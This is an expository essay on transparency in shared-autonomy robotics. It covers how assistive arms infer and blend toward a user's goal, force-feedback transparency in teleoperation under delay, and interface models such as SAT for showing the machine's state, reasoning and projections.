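# Transparency in shared autonomy: how operators understand semi-autonomous systems

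## What shared autonomy is and why its operators are left guessing

In shared autonomy, a person's input and a machine's own decisions together determine what a robot, vehicle or tool does. It lies between direct teleoperation, where a person commands every movement of a distant machine, and full autonomy, where the machine senses, plans and acts on its own. The operator is the person who steers, supervises or can overrule the system. Most researchers in this field use "transparency" to mean the degree to which the operator can tell what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Other engineers, mostly those who build remote-controlled arms and exoskeletons, call a machine transparent when the operator does not notice it at all.

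Shared control is useful for wheelchair-mounted robot arms because the arm can move in more ways than a joystick has directions. In the experiments of *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), participants used a joystick with two degrees of freedom to control an arm with seven. A user who wants to eat a piece of tofu steers roughly towards it. As the robot becomes more confident that the tofu is the goal, it completes the reach, and the user then makes fine adjustments with the joystick.

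*Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) describes surgical robots that add their own motion to the surgeon's to compensate for the beating of the heart, so that the surgeon can operate as if the heart were still. Most readers will know partial driving automation, in which a lane-keeping and obstacle-avoiding system turns the wheel together with the driver. In one design the paper cites, the system computes its steering assistance from the driver's current actions.

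Transparency is the biggest problem for the wheelchair arm, because it has to work out what its user wants, and only the user knows that. The heart robot can measure the heartbeat it has to predict, and the lane-keeping system can follow lane markings. Much of the research is also on assistive robots like the wheelchair arm. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues sorted 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted 49 on assistive robots, 46 on general manipulation (picking things up and putting them down) and 35 on medical robots. They drew the papers from three general robotics venues, so the count probably understates research on surgery, which has its own conferences.

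### Where the terms came from

The idea developed in settings where a person could not steer a machine directly. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which the operator sets goals and a remote automatic routine carries them out. Signal delay was one of the main reasons. *Human Factors in Space Telepresence* (Akin, Howard and Oliveira, 1983) puts the round trip of a signal between an operator on the ground and a robot in Earth orbit at 0.5 to 2 seconds, and at minutes or hours for a robot exploring another planet. An operator who sees the result of every movement two seconds late will struggle to grip a moving object.

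Hagenow and colleagues, whose history of the terms Sheridan reviewed, trace "shared control" to the development of an autonomous control subsystem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. By their account, the first such systems already inferred the operator's intended task from their inputs and acted on that inference.

The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, with a German space robot called ROTEX. *Multisensory shared autonomy* (Hirzinger, Heindl and colleagues, 1992) used it the year before the robot flew on the space shuttle Columbia, at the end of April 1993. The German Aerospace Center's project page, *ROTEX (1988–1993)*, describes a small six-axis arm inside a laboratory rack, with force sensors, nine laser range-finders and a pair of stereo cameras in its gripper. The signal delay was 5 to 7 seconds. Operators on the ground steered using a computer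 graphic that predicted what the arm would do, while onboard feedback loops controlled contact and grasping. The arm assembled a grid structure, connected and disconnected a replaceable unit, and caught an object floating freely in the rack's workspace.

The autonomy in ROTEX was mostly of this local kind. In *ROTEX*, Hirzinger, Brunner and colleagues (1993) use "shared autonomy" to describe the sensory feedback, meaning the machine's ability to complete a command whose purpose was clear. The modern wheelchair arm also infers the purpose, which is riskier.

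Selvaggio and colleagues have proposed distinguishing shared control, in which a human sets how much the machine contributes, from shared autonomy, in which the machine adjusts its own contribution. Hagenow and colleagues considered this and other distinctions but kept using the terms interchangeably because they found that the concepts and the literature overlap too much. That seems right, since the same formula can apply to both, and an operator whose robot arm is moving the wrong way has the same problem under either name.

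### One control cycle

A typical modern system repeats a short loop while the operator steers. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describe this loop in nearly the same way.

It begins with the joystick. The operator's push becomes a command u_h, usually a velocity. The machine also holds a list of candidate goals, for instance the objects that its camera has detected on the table, and a belief b, which is a probability for each of them. When the push arrives, the machine revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

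b′(g) ∝ P(input | g) · b(g)

To update the probability of each goal g, the machine multiplies the old probability by how likely someone who wanted g would be to make this particular push. It then rescales the results for all the goals so that they add up to one.

Computing P(input | g) requires a model of how people steer. Liu and colleagues use a common one, the Boltzmann-rational model, which scores each possible input by how much closer it brings the arm to a given goal, minus a penalty for effort. The probability of an input grows exponentially with its score. A constant in the exponent sets how competent the operator is assumed to be. A push away from the bottle is strong evidence that the bottle isn't the goal when the constant is high, but it shifts the belief only a little when the constant is low, because the push could be a tremor, a slip or a detour.

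Next the machine picks the goal with the highest probability, the inferred goal, and computes its own command u_r towards it. Finally it blends the two commands:

u = (1 − α) u_h + α u_r

Here α, a number from 0 to 1, is the robot's share. (Notation varies. Selvaggio and colleagues use α for the human's share, and Liu and colleagues use β.) In the system that Belsare and colleagues tested, α rises with the machine's confidence in the inferred goal. Liu and colleagues keep the robot's share at a baseline until confidence passes a threshold of 0.6, then let it grow as confidence rises and the arm gets closer. If the operator lets go of the stick, the robot takes full control in their system. The robot's share can become large. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports a level of assistance that rose from about 0.28 to 0.74 during a trial.

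Not all systems work this way. Hagenow and colleagues count input blending in 32 of their 195 papers and the inference of intentions or goals in 22. Other systems give some joints to the person and the rest to the machine, or keep the robot out of unsafe regions with "virtual fixtures", guides that exist only in software. Most of the argument about transparency concerns blending with an inferred goal, because that design hides the most. The operator sees the arm move in response to u, but can't see the belief, the inferred goal, u_r or α.

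### A cup and a bottle

Suppose a cup stands to the left of the arm and a bottle to the right, and the operator wants the cup. The numbers in this example are invented. The operator first swung the arm right to clear the edge of a tray, and the machine now assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bottle being the goal and 0.1 to the cup. The operator then pushes left at 4 cm/s. Under the machine's model of steering, someone who wants the cup is twice as likely to push this way as someone who wants the bottle. The odds of cup to bottle therefore double from 1:9 to 2:9, which lowers the bottle's probability only to about 0.82, so the machine still infers the wrong goal.

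So the robot's own command is 4 cm/s to the right. With α = 0.6 and rightward motion counted as positive, the blend comes to

u = 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × (+4) = +0.8 cm/s

The operator pushes left and the arm drifts slowly right.

Each further push of the same kind doubles the cup's odds again, and the fourth corrects the robot's belief by putting the cup ahead at 16:9. If the designer had made the model more forgiving, so that each push favoured the cup by a factor of only 1.1, the correction would take twenty-four pushes. Until then, the robot's share of the motion outweighs the operator's. The operator would have to push left at 6 cm/s just to hold the arm still, which the joystick may not allow.

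The operator cannot tell from a rightward drift of 0.8 cm/s what is causing it. The robot may have guessed the operator's goal wrong, the operator's push may have been too weak to register against the robot's share of the control, or something may be broken, such as a joystick axis out of calibration or a camera that puts the cup in the wrong place. Each cause calls for a different response. If the push was too weak, the operator should push harder. If the robot guessed wrong, it may work better to steer in a way that only someone reaching for the cup would. If something is broken, the sensible response is to stop. Pushing harder on a joystick with a reversed axis, for example, sends the arm faster in the wrong direction.

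The drift might even be deliberate. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a table-clearing robot whose user steers towards the left of two bottles, which is the worse choice for the task. The robot estimates how likely the user is to switch and moves to guide them to the better bottle, so a pull to the right is a suggestion to the user.

The operator's goal may also be missing from the system's list. Most systems of this type start with a fixed set of possible goals, and *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) points out that the operator will eventually reach for something outside that set. If the operator wants a spoon but the list holds only a cup and a bottle, the probabilities of those two goals must still add up to one. The system can then assign a very high probability to the wrong goal.

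Correct guesses also cause trouble, though it is easier to overlook. If the robot had inferred that the goal was the cup, both commands would have pointed left at 4 cm/s, and so would the blend, so the arm would have moved exactly as it would with no help. Liu and colleagues describe this as one of two failures that arise when the operator cannot see which goal the robot has inferred. In the first, the robot has inferred the right goal, but the operator cannot tell and keeps steering when they could have let go. In the second, the robot has inferred the wrong goal, and the operator finds out only once the arm is visibly off course and needs a large correction. The second failure gets worse when the objects are close together. If a cup and a bottle are on opposite sides, the error shows within a few centimetres, but if they are side by side, the arm can travel most of the way before its path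 shows the error.

This matters much more to a person who depends on the arm for meals than it does in a laboratory test with plastic cups. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that assistive robots can leave their users feeling disempowered and vulnerable when the autonomy misreads a goal. It proposes shared autonomy itself as the remedy, with the person supplying the intent and keeping the final say. But as the arithmetic above shows, at α = 0.6 the person's decision can take some time to take effect.

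### Four terms for what goes wrong

Researchers describe the operator's side of shared autonomy mostly in terms borrowed from studies of pilots, plant controllers and other people who supervise automatic systems.

The engineer Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will follow. The operator in the example can see the arm moving right but does not understand what the movement means, and so cannot tell whether the arm will soon turn back or carry on to the bottle.

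Reducing workload, the mental effort a task demands, is the usual argument for sharing control. Workload can also be an argument against transparency, because operators have to attend to whatever the machine displays. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, point out that extra information takes effort to absorb but may save operators the effort of working out the same thing unaided. Most workload measurements come from a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, which Hagenow and colleagues found to be the most common evaluation tool in their sample. They also found that 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants and that the median among the larger studies was 10, so small differences in workload deserve some suspicion.

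Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that the operator relies on the machine when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. An operator who trusts the arm too little fights it when it is correctly heading for the cup, and one who trusts it too much lets it go on to the bottle even though the operator wants the cup. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise an influential, testable hypothesis by Lee and See that people will rely on automation appropriately if they can see its purpose, its past performance and a simplified account of how it reaches its results.

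Complacency is failing to notice a machine's errors because one has stopped checking for them. It tends to develop when the machine performs well. van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively when needed. For example, a user whose robotic arm has fetched the right object forty times in a row has little reason to watch it the next time.

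### A suitcase word

If operators struggle because the machine's guess is hidden, transparency would seem to be the solution. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a short review of the literature, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) found that "transparency" has many meanings in this setting. They called it a "suitcase word", a term they borrowed from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, for a word with several meanings packed inside it.

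The most common meaning in the review was that the operator can observe and predict the system's behaviour. A closely related meaning treats transparency as a way for person and machine to share an intention and an awareness of the situation. Some authors treat transparency as a property of the interface, often using the three-level SAT model of what an interface should show, and others equate it with explanations in ordinary language. In work on exoskeletons and remote-controlled arms, mechanical transparency means that the wearer or operator feels no resistance from the machine. Transparency can also mean traceability, so that investigators can establish after an accident why a robot acted as it did. One such proposal would give robots an "ethical black box" modelled on the flight recorder. The review also separates robot-to-human transparency, which concerns the person's understanding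 of the machine, from robot-of-human transparency, which concerns the machine's information about the person, and it concentrates on the first.

These categories overlap, and they mix results with the means of achieving them. Predictability is a result a designer might want, for example, while an explanation is one way to get it. The review is more useful as a record of how people talk about transparency than as a theory. It also credits transparency with better performance, fewer human errors and greater trust, but those claims need experimental evidence, which a collection of definitions can't provide.

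Alonso and de la Puente concluded that algorithms for mechanical transparency and touch-based interfaces were numerous and mature, while those for making a system observable, predictable, legible or explainable were fewer and had appeared only recently. They based this on a selection of papers, not a systematic count, but the dates in their bibliography support it. Hokayem and Spong had published a historical survey of two-way teleoperation by 2006, while Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's paper on motion that reveals a robot's goal dates from 2013.

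The gap has narrowed since then. The methods of Liu and colleagues and Belsare and colleagues are designed to let an operator know, during live control, which goal a machine has inferred. But Hagenow and colleagues, who looked at a much larger and later body of work, still found that researchers concentrate on when to request help and how to blend inputs, while comparatively few study how to make the interaction good for the person.

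Transparency has many meanings, but the division that matters for design is between what van de Merwe and colleagues call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". Operators see through a machine when they perceive the task as though the machine were not there, like a view through a clean window. To achieve this, engineers remove delay, friction and anything else that reminds the operator of the equipment. Seeing into a machine means perceiving its workings, which engineers support by adding cues such as an on-screen frame around the object that the machine has inferred.

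The two aims conflict in the case of the cup and the bottle. Seeing through the machine means that the operator feels nothing of it between their hand and the cup, so a robot that contributes 60 per cent of the motion based on its own guess already fails this requirement. Seeing into the machine allows the robot to contribute, as long as the operator can find out about the bottle before the arm gets there.

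Researchers have developed four views of how to make a shared autonomy system transparent. One holds that the operator should see through the machine, without feeling its presence. The other three hold that the operator should see into it, whether through an interface that shows its state, reasoning and next steps, through motion that reveals the robot's goal, or through explanations of its decisions.

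## The view that the operator should not feel the machine

A surgeon who cuts by hand feels the tissue and hardly notices the scalpel. A remote-controlled instrument puts motors, gears, cables and software between the hand and the tissue, and the surgeon feels only what gets through them. Engineers who want mechanical transparency try to transmit all the forces from the tissue to the hand without adding any from the machine itself.

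The early history of the field supports them. In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz built machines for handling radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. Operators controlled the first ones with on-off switches and felt nothing, and the work was slow and awkward (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, *Telerobotics*, 2016). Goertz then connected pairs of arms with gears, linkages and cables, so that operators could use natural hand movements and feel forces and vibrations through the structure. Because he replaced the switches and added touch at the same time, the change doesn't isolate the effect of touch. But he valued the feel enough to reproduce it electrically when he wanted to move operators farther from the material than a linkage allowed.

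The argument that operators should not feel the machine is mostly about skill. People already know how to judge by hand whether a screw has caught its thread or a needle has met something hard. If the equipment adds nothing of its own to what they feel, they can use that knowledge at a distance and keep their attention on the task, without first having to get used to drag or slack in the machine. In *Maneuverability of Master-Slave Telemanipulation Systems*, first published in Japanese in 1990, Yokokohji and Yoshikawa (2001) complained that the manipulators of the time demanded special skills and that operators found it hard to use them for long.

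Still, operators can manage without force feedback, even in surgery. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg using a robot that returned no force, so the surgeon worked by sight. We can't tell from one successful operation whether touch would have made it easier or safer.

### What a perfect match would be

In bilateral teleoperation, the operator moves a device, the remote robot copies the movement, and motors in the device push back on the operator's hand with the force that the robot meets. Yokokohji and Yoshikawa defined a perfect system as one in which the device and the robot are always in the same position, and the force between hand and device always equals the force between robot and object, whatever the object is. Operators would then move and feel exactly as if they were holding the object themselves.

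Engineers usually state the same ideal in terms of impedance, which is how strongly something pushes back when a person moves it. Yokokohji and Yoshikawa model it with three properties:

force = mass × acceleration + damping × velocity + stiffness × displacement

A heavy object resists being sped up, honey resists being stirred quickly, and a spring resists being held away from its resting position. Impedance covers all three kinds of resistance, and in a perfect system the impedance at the operator's hand equals that of the remote object. Yokokohji and Yoshikawa tested their performance measures on simulated objects with stiffnesses of 10, 1,000 and 40,000 newtons per metre (N/m). Holding a finger one centimetre into these objects would take 0.1, 10 and 400 newtons respectively, and 400 newtons is about the weight of a 40-kilogram load. A good system has to convey this whole range of stiffness.

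The connection between the device and the robot has a stiffness of its own, though, and it spoils the match. Suppose the robot presses on a wall with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m and the control software links device and robot like a spring of 1,000 N/m. The two springs are in series, so the operator feels

1 / (1/3,000 + 1/1,000) = 750 N/m

If the operator pushes with 7.5 newtons, their hand moves 10 millimetres. The wall gives way by only 2.5 millimetres and the coupling takes up the other 7.5, so the wall feels a quarter as stiff as it is.

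The distortion is worst for hard objects. A wall ten times stiffer, at 30,000 N/m, would feel like 968 N/m through the same coupling. That is less than a third stiffer than the first wall would feel, so the operator would have trouble telling wood from steel. A soft object of 100 N/m would feel like 91 N/m, so the operator could judge a sponge fairly well.

Designers can make the coupling stiffer, and they can also send more information through it. *Stability and transparency in bilateral teleoperation* (Lawrence, 1993) analysed a four-channel design that carries both velocity and force in both directions, and found that using all four channels properly was critical for conveying impedance accurately. *Bilateral control of master-slave manipulators for ideal kinesthetic coupling* (Yokokohji and Yoshikawa, 1994) set out a theoretical ideal and tested it in experiments. The online archive Robogaku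 shows two of the tasks, pressing on a fixed aluminium plate and pressing on a sponge. These are sensible choices because a coupling behaves so differently with hard and soft objects.

### Why engineers settle for less

Perfect transparency leaves no margin for error, because the controller has to cancel the mass of both the operator's device and the robot. In Yokokohji and Yoshikawa's numerical example, each arm weighs 2 kilograms, so an operator who moves the device in empty air through a simple position coupling is moving 4 kilograms. To make that mass vanish, the motors have to push in exact proportion to the acceleration. Yokokohji and Yoshikawa proved that, within their general family of controllers, none can match the forces without using acceleration signals, which are hard to measure. If the software is set for a 2.1-kilogram arm and the arm weighs 2, the arm behaves as though it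 had a mass of minus 100 grams. It pushes in whatever direction it is already accelerating, and it could run away if the operator let go.

Delay makes matters worse because the force the operator feels is out of date. Suppose everything beyond the device acts as one spring of 750 N/m, and the force arrives 20 milliseconds late. An operator who presses inwards at 10 centimetres per second travels 2 millimetres in that time. At a depth of 5 millimetres they should feel 3.75 newtons, but they feel 2.25 newtons, the force for a depth of 3 millimetres. On the way out at the same speed, they feel 5.25 newtons at that depth, the force for 7 millimetres. The spring resists too little on the way in and pushes too hard on the way out, so the operator gets back more energy than they put in. If nothing absorbs the extra energy, a gentle touch can turn into a series of bounces, each harder than the last.

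The error in the force is stiffness times speed times delay. Doubling the stiffness to give a more faithful feel therefore doubles the error as well, so transparency conflicts with stability. *Unifying bilateral teleoperation* similarly attributes the danger of instability in the four-channel design to the tight coupling of device and robot, each of which depends on the other's position and on the forces that both sense. *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025), which deals with scaled motion and force under arbitrary delay, concludes from its equations that no design can have perfect transparency and stability together, but finds that well-chosen control gains still give a good level of transparency.

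The quality of force feedback depends heavily on the communication link. Niemeyer and colleagues contrast two German space robots. ROTEX had a delay of several seconds, which made force feedback infeasible, so its designers left it out. An operator moving at 10 centimetres per second would have travelled half a metre or more before feeling the first contact. ROKVISS, which worked on the outside of the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010, had a direct link to the ground station with a delay of about 20 milliseconds. Its operators had high-fidelity force feedback. Computer networks are harder to design for than either link, because the delay varies and some data never arrive.

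One common remedy is to track the system's energy. A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received. Passive parts joined together form a passive system, so as long as the operator's arm and the remote object behave passively, the designer needs to know little else about them. This is useful because an arm's stiffness changes whenever its owner tenses a muscle. In the time-domain passivity approach, software multiplies force by velocity at every instant to calculate the energy flowing in and out. If more has come out than gone in, the controller adds damping to dissipate the excess.

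This correction changes what the operator feels. The simplest fix in the example above would be to limit the outward force at each depth to the inward force at that depth. At 5 millimetres the operator would then feel 2.25 newtons in both directions, as if the wall had a stiffness of 450 N/m. If they pressed at half the speed, the same wall would feel like 600 N/m. Better controllers distort the feel less, but any damping the software adds still makes the operator feel a force that no remote object produced. Because the correction changes with speed and delay, the operator can't simply learn to adjust for a fixed error, such as everything feeling 40 per cent too soft.

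### Machines that people wear

The wearer of an exoskeleton is strapped into the robot and moves with it, so there is no remote end and the criterion is simpler. According to Alonso and de la Puente, an exoskeleton is mechanically transparent if it follows the wearer's movement exactly without applying any force that the wearer can feel. In practice, designers try to minimize the resistance.

Their review mentions two ways of doing this. One is to predict the movement. A motor that only reacts cannot start until the limb pushes against the frame, so the wearer meets resistance at the start of every step or reach. If the controller can anticipate the movement, the frame can start moving with the limb. The other way is to train the wearer to move in a way that the machine can follow easily. When an exoskeleton's low resistance has been measured only on practised users, the result may therefore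 be partly due to their training rather than the machine.

Prediction also brings back the problem of the hidden guess. If the controller predicts a step forward and the wearer turns instead, the frame pushes the leg the wrong way and the wearer feels it. In rehabilitation, the patient should sometimes feel the machine. In an example from Alonso and de la Puente, the robot applies a force to the patient, who then finishes the movement. The robot should be unfelt only while the patient finishes the movement, because the initial push is the treatment.

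### Help that nobody feels

Assistance raises the same difficulty in teleoperation. Yokokohji and Yoshikawa's perfect system keeps positions and forces equal at the two ends. Suppose a machine adds its own push to the remote robot. If the designer keeps the positions equal, the object receives the operator's force plus the machine's, so the forces at the two ends differ. Keeping the forces equal instead makes the robot move somewhere the operator's hand has not gone. Any assistance that has an effect therefore breaks one of the two matches, so a machine that helps can't be wholly transparent in the mechanical sense, however good its motors are.

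A defender of the view could answer that the ideal was never so strict. Yokokohji and Yoshikawa allow a fixed scale between the two ends, for handling very small or very heavy objects. Operators can learn a constant ratio, even when the tool moves only a tenth as far as the hand. The surgical robot that compensates for a beating heart is a better example, since no surgeon would want to feel that correction.

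This is a good answer for help that does not depend on what the operator wants. The heartbeat is the same whether the surgeon means to cut or to stitch. But the wheelchair arm's push depends on a guess about the user's goal, so the user has no constant ratio to learn. If the designer hides that push from the user's hand, the user feels nothing unusual when the arm mistakenly heads for the bottle.

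Giving up the machine's help is not obviously better. A transparent link conveys the operator's errors as faithfully as their skill, and an operator about to crush something fragile may want the machine to intervene. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) notes the extensive research on realistic force and position feedback, and argues that teleoperation urgently needs systems that can anticipate and prevent irreversible failures.

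The best reply to this view is that the operator should feel the machine's help through touch. If the robot arm is pulling towards the bottle, the motors in the operator's device can pull the hand the same way. The operator can then feel the direction of the pull without looking away from the table, and can resist it with the same hand. Many laboratories already have suitable equipment. Hagenow and colleagues counted haptic input, meaning devices that work through touch and force, in 44 of the 195 papers they reviewed. Alonso and de la Puente also list touch among the channels for informing an operator about a robot's state.

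I would expect this to work best when the alternatives lie in clearly different directions.

A pull to the right is informative if the cup is on the left and the bottle on the right, but if they stand side by side, it reveals no more than the arm's motion does. The operator also feels contact forces and the machine's guidance through the same hand. An operator who feels 3 newtons can't tell whether all of it comes from the arm pressing against the edge of a tray, or whether 1 newton comes from the tray and 2 from the guidance. Drivers who share a steering wheel with a lane-keeping system face a similar ambiguity. Designers can reduce it by keeping the signals distinct, for instance by using vibration for the robot's contribution and steady forces for contact with objects. But either signal is useful only if the operator notices it, so this solution abandons the aim of a machine that the operator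 doesn't feel.

### Letting the delay decide

In recent work on teleoperation, the robot does more when the feel is poor. In *Network-aware Shared Autonomy in Bilateral Teleoperation* (Chen, Michel and colleagues, 2024), a controller on the robot's side has some prior information about the task and adjusts its level of autonomy as the delay and the jitter (the variation in the delay) change. A time-domain passivity controller keeps the communication channel from generating energy.

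*Enhancing Shared Autonomy in Teleoperation under Network Delay* (Gulecyuz, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) goes further, because its robot starts without the skill and gradually learns it from the operator's demonstrations. *NetLfD*, an earlier paper on the same problem by Gulecyuz, Von Buren and colleagues, explains that a poor network can also harm what the robot learns, because it keeps operators from giving good demonstrations.

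The 2025 method changes three parts of the system. First, when it predicts the operator's intent, it allows for the fact that the operator is responding to delayed feedback. A push to the left may be a sensible correction to where the arm was half a second ago, but a poor clue to the goal if the software compares it with where the arm is now. Second, the method sets the balance of control by weighing the operator's confidence, which it assumes falls with delay, against the robot's confidence in what it has learned. Third, it accounts for energy flowing through three ports. Ordinary bilateral teleoperation has two, one at the operator's end and one at the robot's. Gulecyuz and colleagues use three because combining the forces of a person and an autonomous controller can destabilise the system even without delay.

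They tested the method with 12 participants and report that it improved intent prediction accuracy, task performance and the quality of the autonomy the robot had learned by the end. Twelve is a normal number for this field but too few to show how the method would suit different kinds of operator. None of the three results measures whether the participants knew what the robot was trying to do.

The delays in such experiments are also more regular than real ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* (2026) notes that earlier studies of shared autonomy under delay, including one that blends commands according to delay and the robot's confidence, added the delay artificially. Its system runs over a live, congested 5G network but blends the two commands with fixed weights. This method is cruder, though an operator has a chance of getting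 used to it. There is no settled rule for choosing the weights. *User-customizable Shared Control* (2024) calls the right balance of autonomy an open problem and uses virtual reality to let operators modify the robot's inner workings.

The longer the delay on a slow link, the less the operator can learn through the hand. If the robot's share of control grows with the delay, more of the motion also comes from the robot's guess about what the operator wants. If the robot guesses that the operator wants the bottle, the operator will need some other way to find out.

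## The view that the interface should show what the machine is doing, why, and what comes next

An operator who cannot feel that the arm is heading for the bottle could still see it on a screen or hear it from a loudspeaker. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman made the general argument for such feedback in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). He argued that automated machines worked well in normal conditions but gave the people in charge so little feedback that they were unprepared when something went wrong. He blamed this lack of feedback, rather than automation itself, for industrial accidents that many people at the time attributed to "overautomation".

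His cases come from aviation. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot kept the plane from turning right until it could compensate no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot corrected for a weight imbalance of about 2,000 pounds without alerting the crew while fuel poured out of one wing. That crew found out in time because the second officer noticed a puzzling gauge reading and mentioned it to the captain.

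Norman then imagines that the captain hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flying is automatic in both cases. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably mention it and wonder aloud why.

Norman also describes the 1979 crash of a commuter plane on Cape Cod to show that silence can be dangerous even without automation. The first officer said the approach was too low and got no answer. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead from a heart attack, but he rarely answered anyway, so his silence did not alarm the first officer. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign subtle incapacity during simulated approaches, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

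The Cape Cod crash supports Norman's claim that missing feedback is dangerous, but it doesn't show that missing feedback is the only problem with automation. Norman himself says that relying on automatic systems may have eroded pilots' manual skills, which better feedback wouldn't restore.

Norman's own cases also show that the remedy is harder than it sounds. The autopilots turned the same control wheels that the pilots use, so the crews could in principle have seen the correction building up. In the fuel leak case, nobody noticed the turned wheel until after the second officer had spoken. An operator who watches the arm drift to the right can likewise see the evidence but has nothing to explain it. Norman therefore wanted something closer to a colleague's running commentary than to another dial, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. His example of what not to do was giving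 every instrument its own alarm.

In a later essay on automated cars, Norman restates the argument as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent. Feedback alone won't solve that problem, because it only helps people who are still paying attention.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two capabilities that designers should build into a machine from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means that users can redirect it fluently when they see a need to. Because observability is relative to the process, accurate information is not always enough. An exact readout of a robot arm's seven joint angles, for example, would not help anyone judge whether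 the arm was about to reach a cup.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida turned this general demand into a list of things to show. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) treats transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The paper's SAT model takes its three levels from Endsley's account of situation awareness as perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

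The cup and bottle example shows what each level would add. As before, the operator pushes left toward the cup while the arm drifts right at 0.8 cm/s. The bottle's probability is 0.82, and the robot's share is 0.6.

Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The display might outline the bottle, label it "target", draw an arrow to the right for the robot's own command, and fill a gauge to 60 per cent. The outline alone would help the operator see why the arm is drifting. If it surrounds the bottle, the robot has chosen the wrong target, but if it surrounds the cup and the arm still moves right, the operator should suspect a fault and stop.

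Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the action and the constraints the machine considered. The display might read, "Your first swing to the right favoured the bottle. Your last push favoured the cup, two to one." It might also shade the tray the arm must avoid and list the goals under consideration, the cup and the bottle. Someone who wants a spoon could see that it is not on the list and that steering will therefore not correct the robot's guess.

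Chen and colleagues illustrate this level with software that recommends unmanned vehicles for a mission. The size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well it suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the software did not recommend the nearest vehicle.

Level 3 covers projections, with their likelihood of success and their uncertainty, and limitations such as the machine's reliability. The display might draw the predicted path to the bottle and mark where the gripper will be in two seconds at its present speed, 1.6 centimetres further right. It might also give the odds, 82 per cent for the bottle and 18 per cent for the cup, and add, "Three more pushes like the last will switch the target to the cup." That message is probably the most useful thing on any of the three displays, because it predicts the effect of the operator's own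 actions. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because it assumes the next pushes will resemble the last one.

Designers must also decide how to show probabilities. Chen and colleagues review evidence that people misread extreme ones. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but in odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1. They find the literature unclear about the best format, though it suggests that people judge relative uncertainty more easily from graphics than from numbers. An outline that fades as the robot's confidence drops might therefore work better than a figure such as "82 per cent".

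An interface doesn't always need to show all three levels. Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues say that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3). This applies to someone steering a machine to lift a cup, since few people could read two sentences of justification while steering.

### What the machine has concluded about the person

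The 2014 version of the SAT model mostly covers what the machine reports about itself. In 2013, Joseph Lyons proposed that a robot should also report what it has inferred about the person. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes Lyons's scheme in detail.

Robot-to-human transparency, which concerns the robot itself, has four components. The operator should understand the robot's purpose, including whether it can override a person's instruction. The operator should also know its current task, its progress and its tendency to make errors. The third component is how the robot reaches decisions, which helps the operator tell when to take over. Lyons's example is a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who knows this will be wary of the robot when someone has compromised the sensors.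 The fourth component is what the robot perceives of its surroundings.

Robot-of-human transparency has two components. The first is a shared understanding of who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the system currently has. For the wheelchair arm, this includes the robot's share. The second is the person's state. Lyons envisioned a robot that detects fatigue or distress, alerts the person, and recommends that the robot take on more of the work.

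The most important thing a shared-autonomy system infers about its operator is their goal. Lyons's examples don't include this inference, but Alonso and de la Puente list intent recognition under robot-of-human transparency and cite two systems that report the recognised intent to the operator. This placement makes sense, but it blurs Lyons's distinction because the wheelchair arm has no goal apart from its estimate of the user's. An outline around the bottle therefore shows both what the robot is doing and what it has inferred about the user.

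The wording of a message can show whether the robot is making its own choice or guessing what the user wants. "Reaching for the bottle" could describe a deliberate choice, as with the table-clearing robot that steers its user towards the better of two bottles. "You seem to want the bottle" makes clear that the robot is guessing, so the user knows what to correct.

Under Lyons's scheme, the display should also show the machine's estimate of how well the person steers, since that estimate changes what the robot does. A user with a tremor may like a forgiving setting on most days, but on a good day they may be baffled by how slowly the robot changes its guess about their goal.

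### Observability, predictability and directability

A rival scheme keeps Christoffersen and Woods's two requirements and adds predictability. Its premise is that people and robots who work together depend on each other, so each needs to see, anticipate, and influence what the other does.

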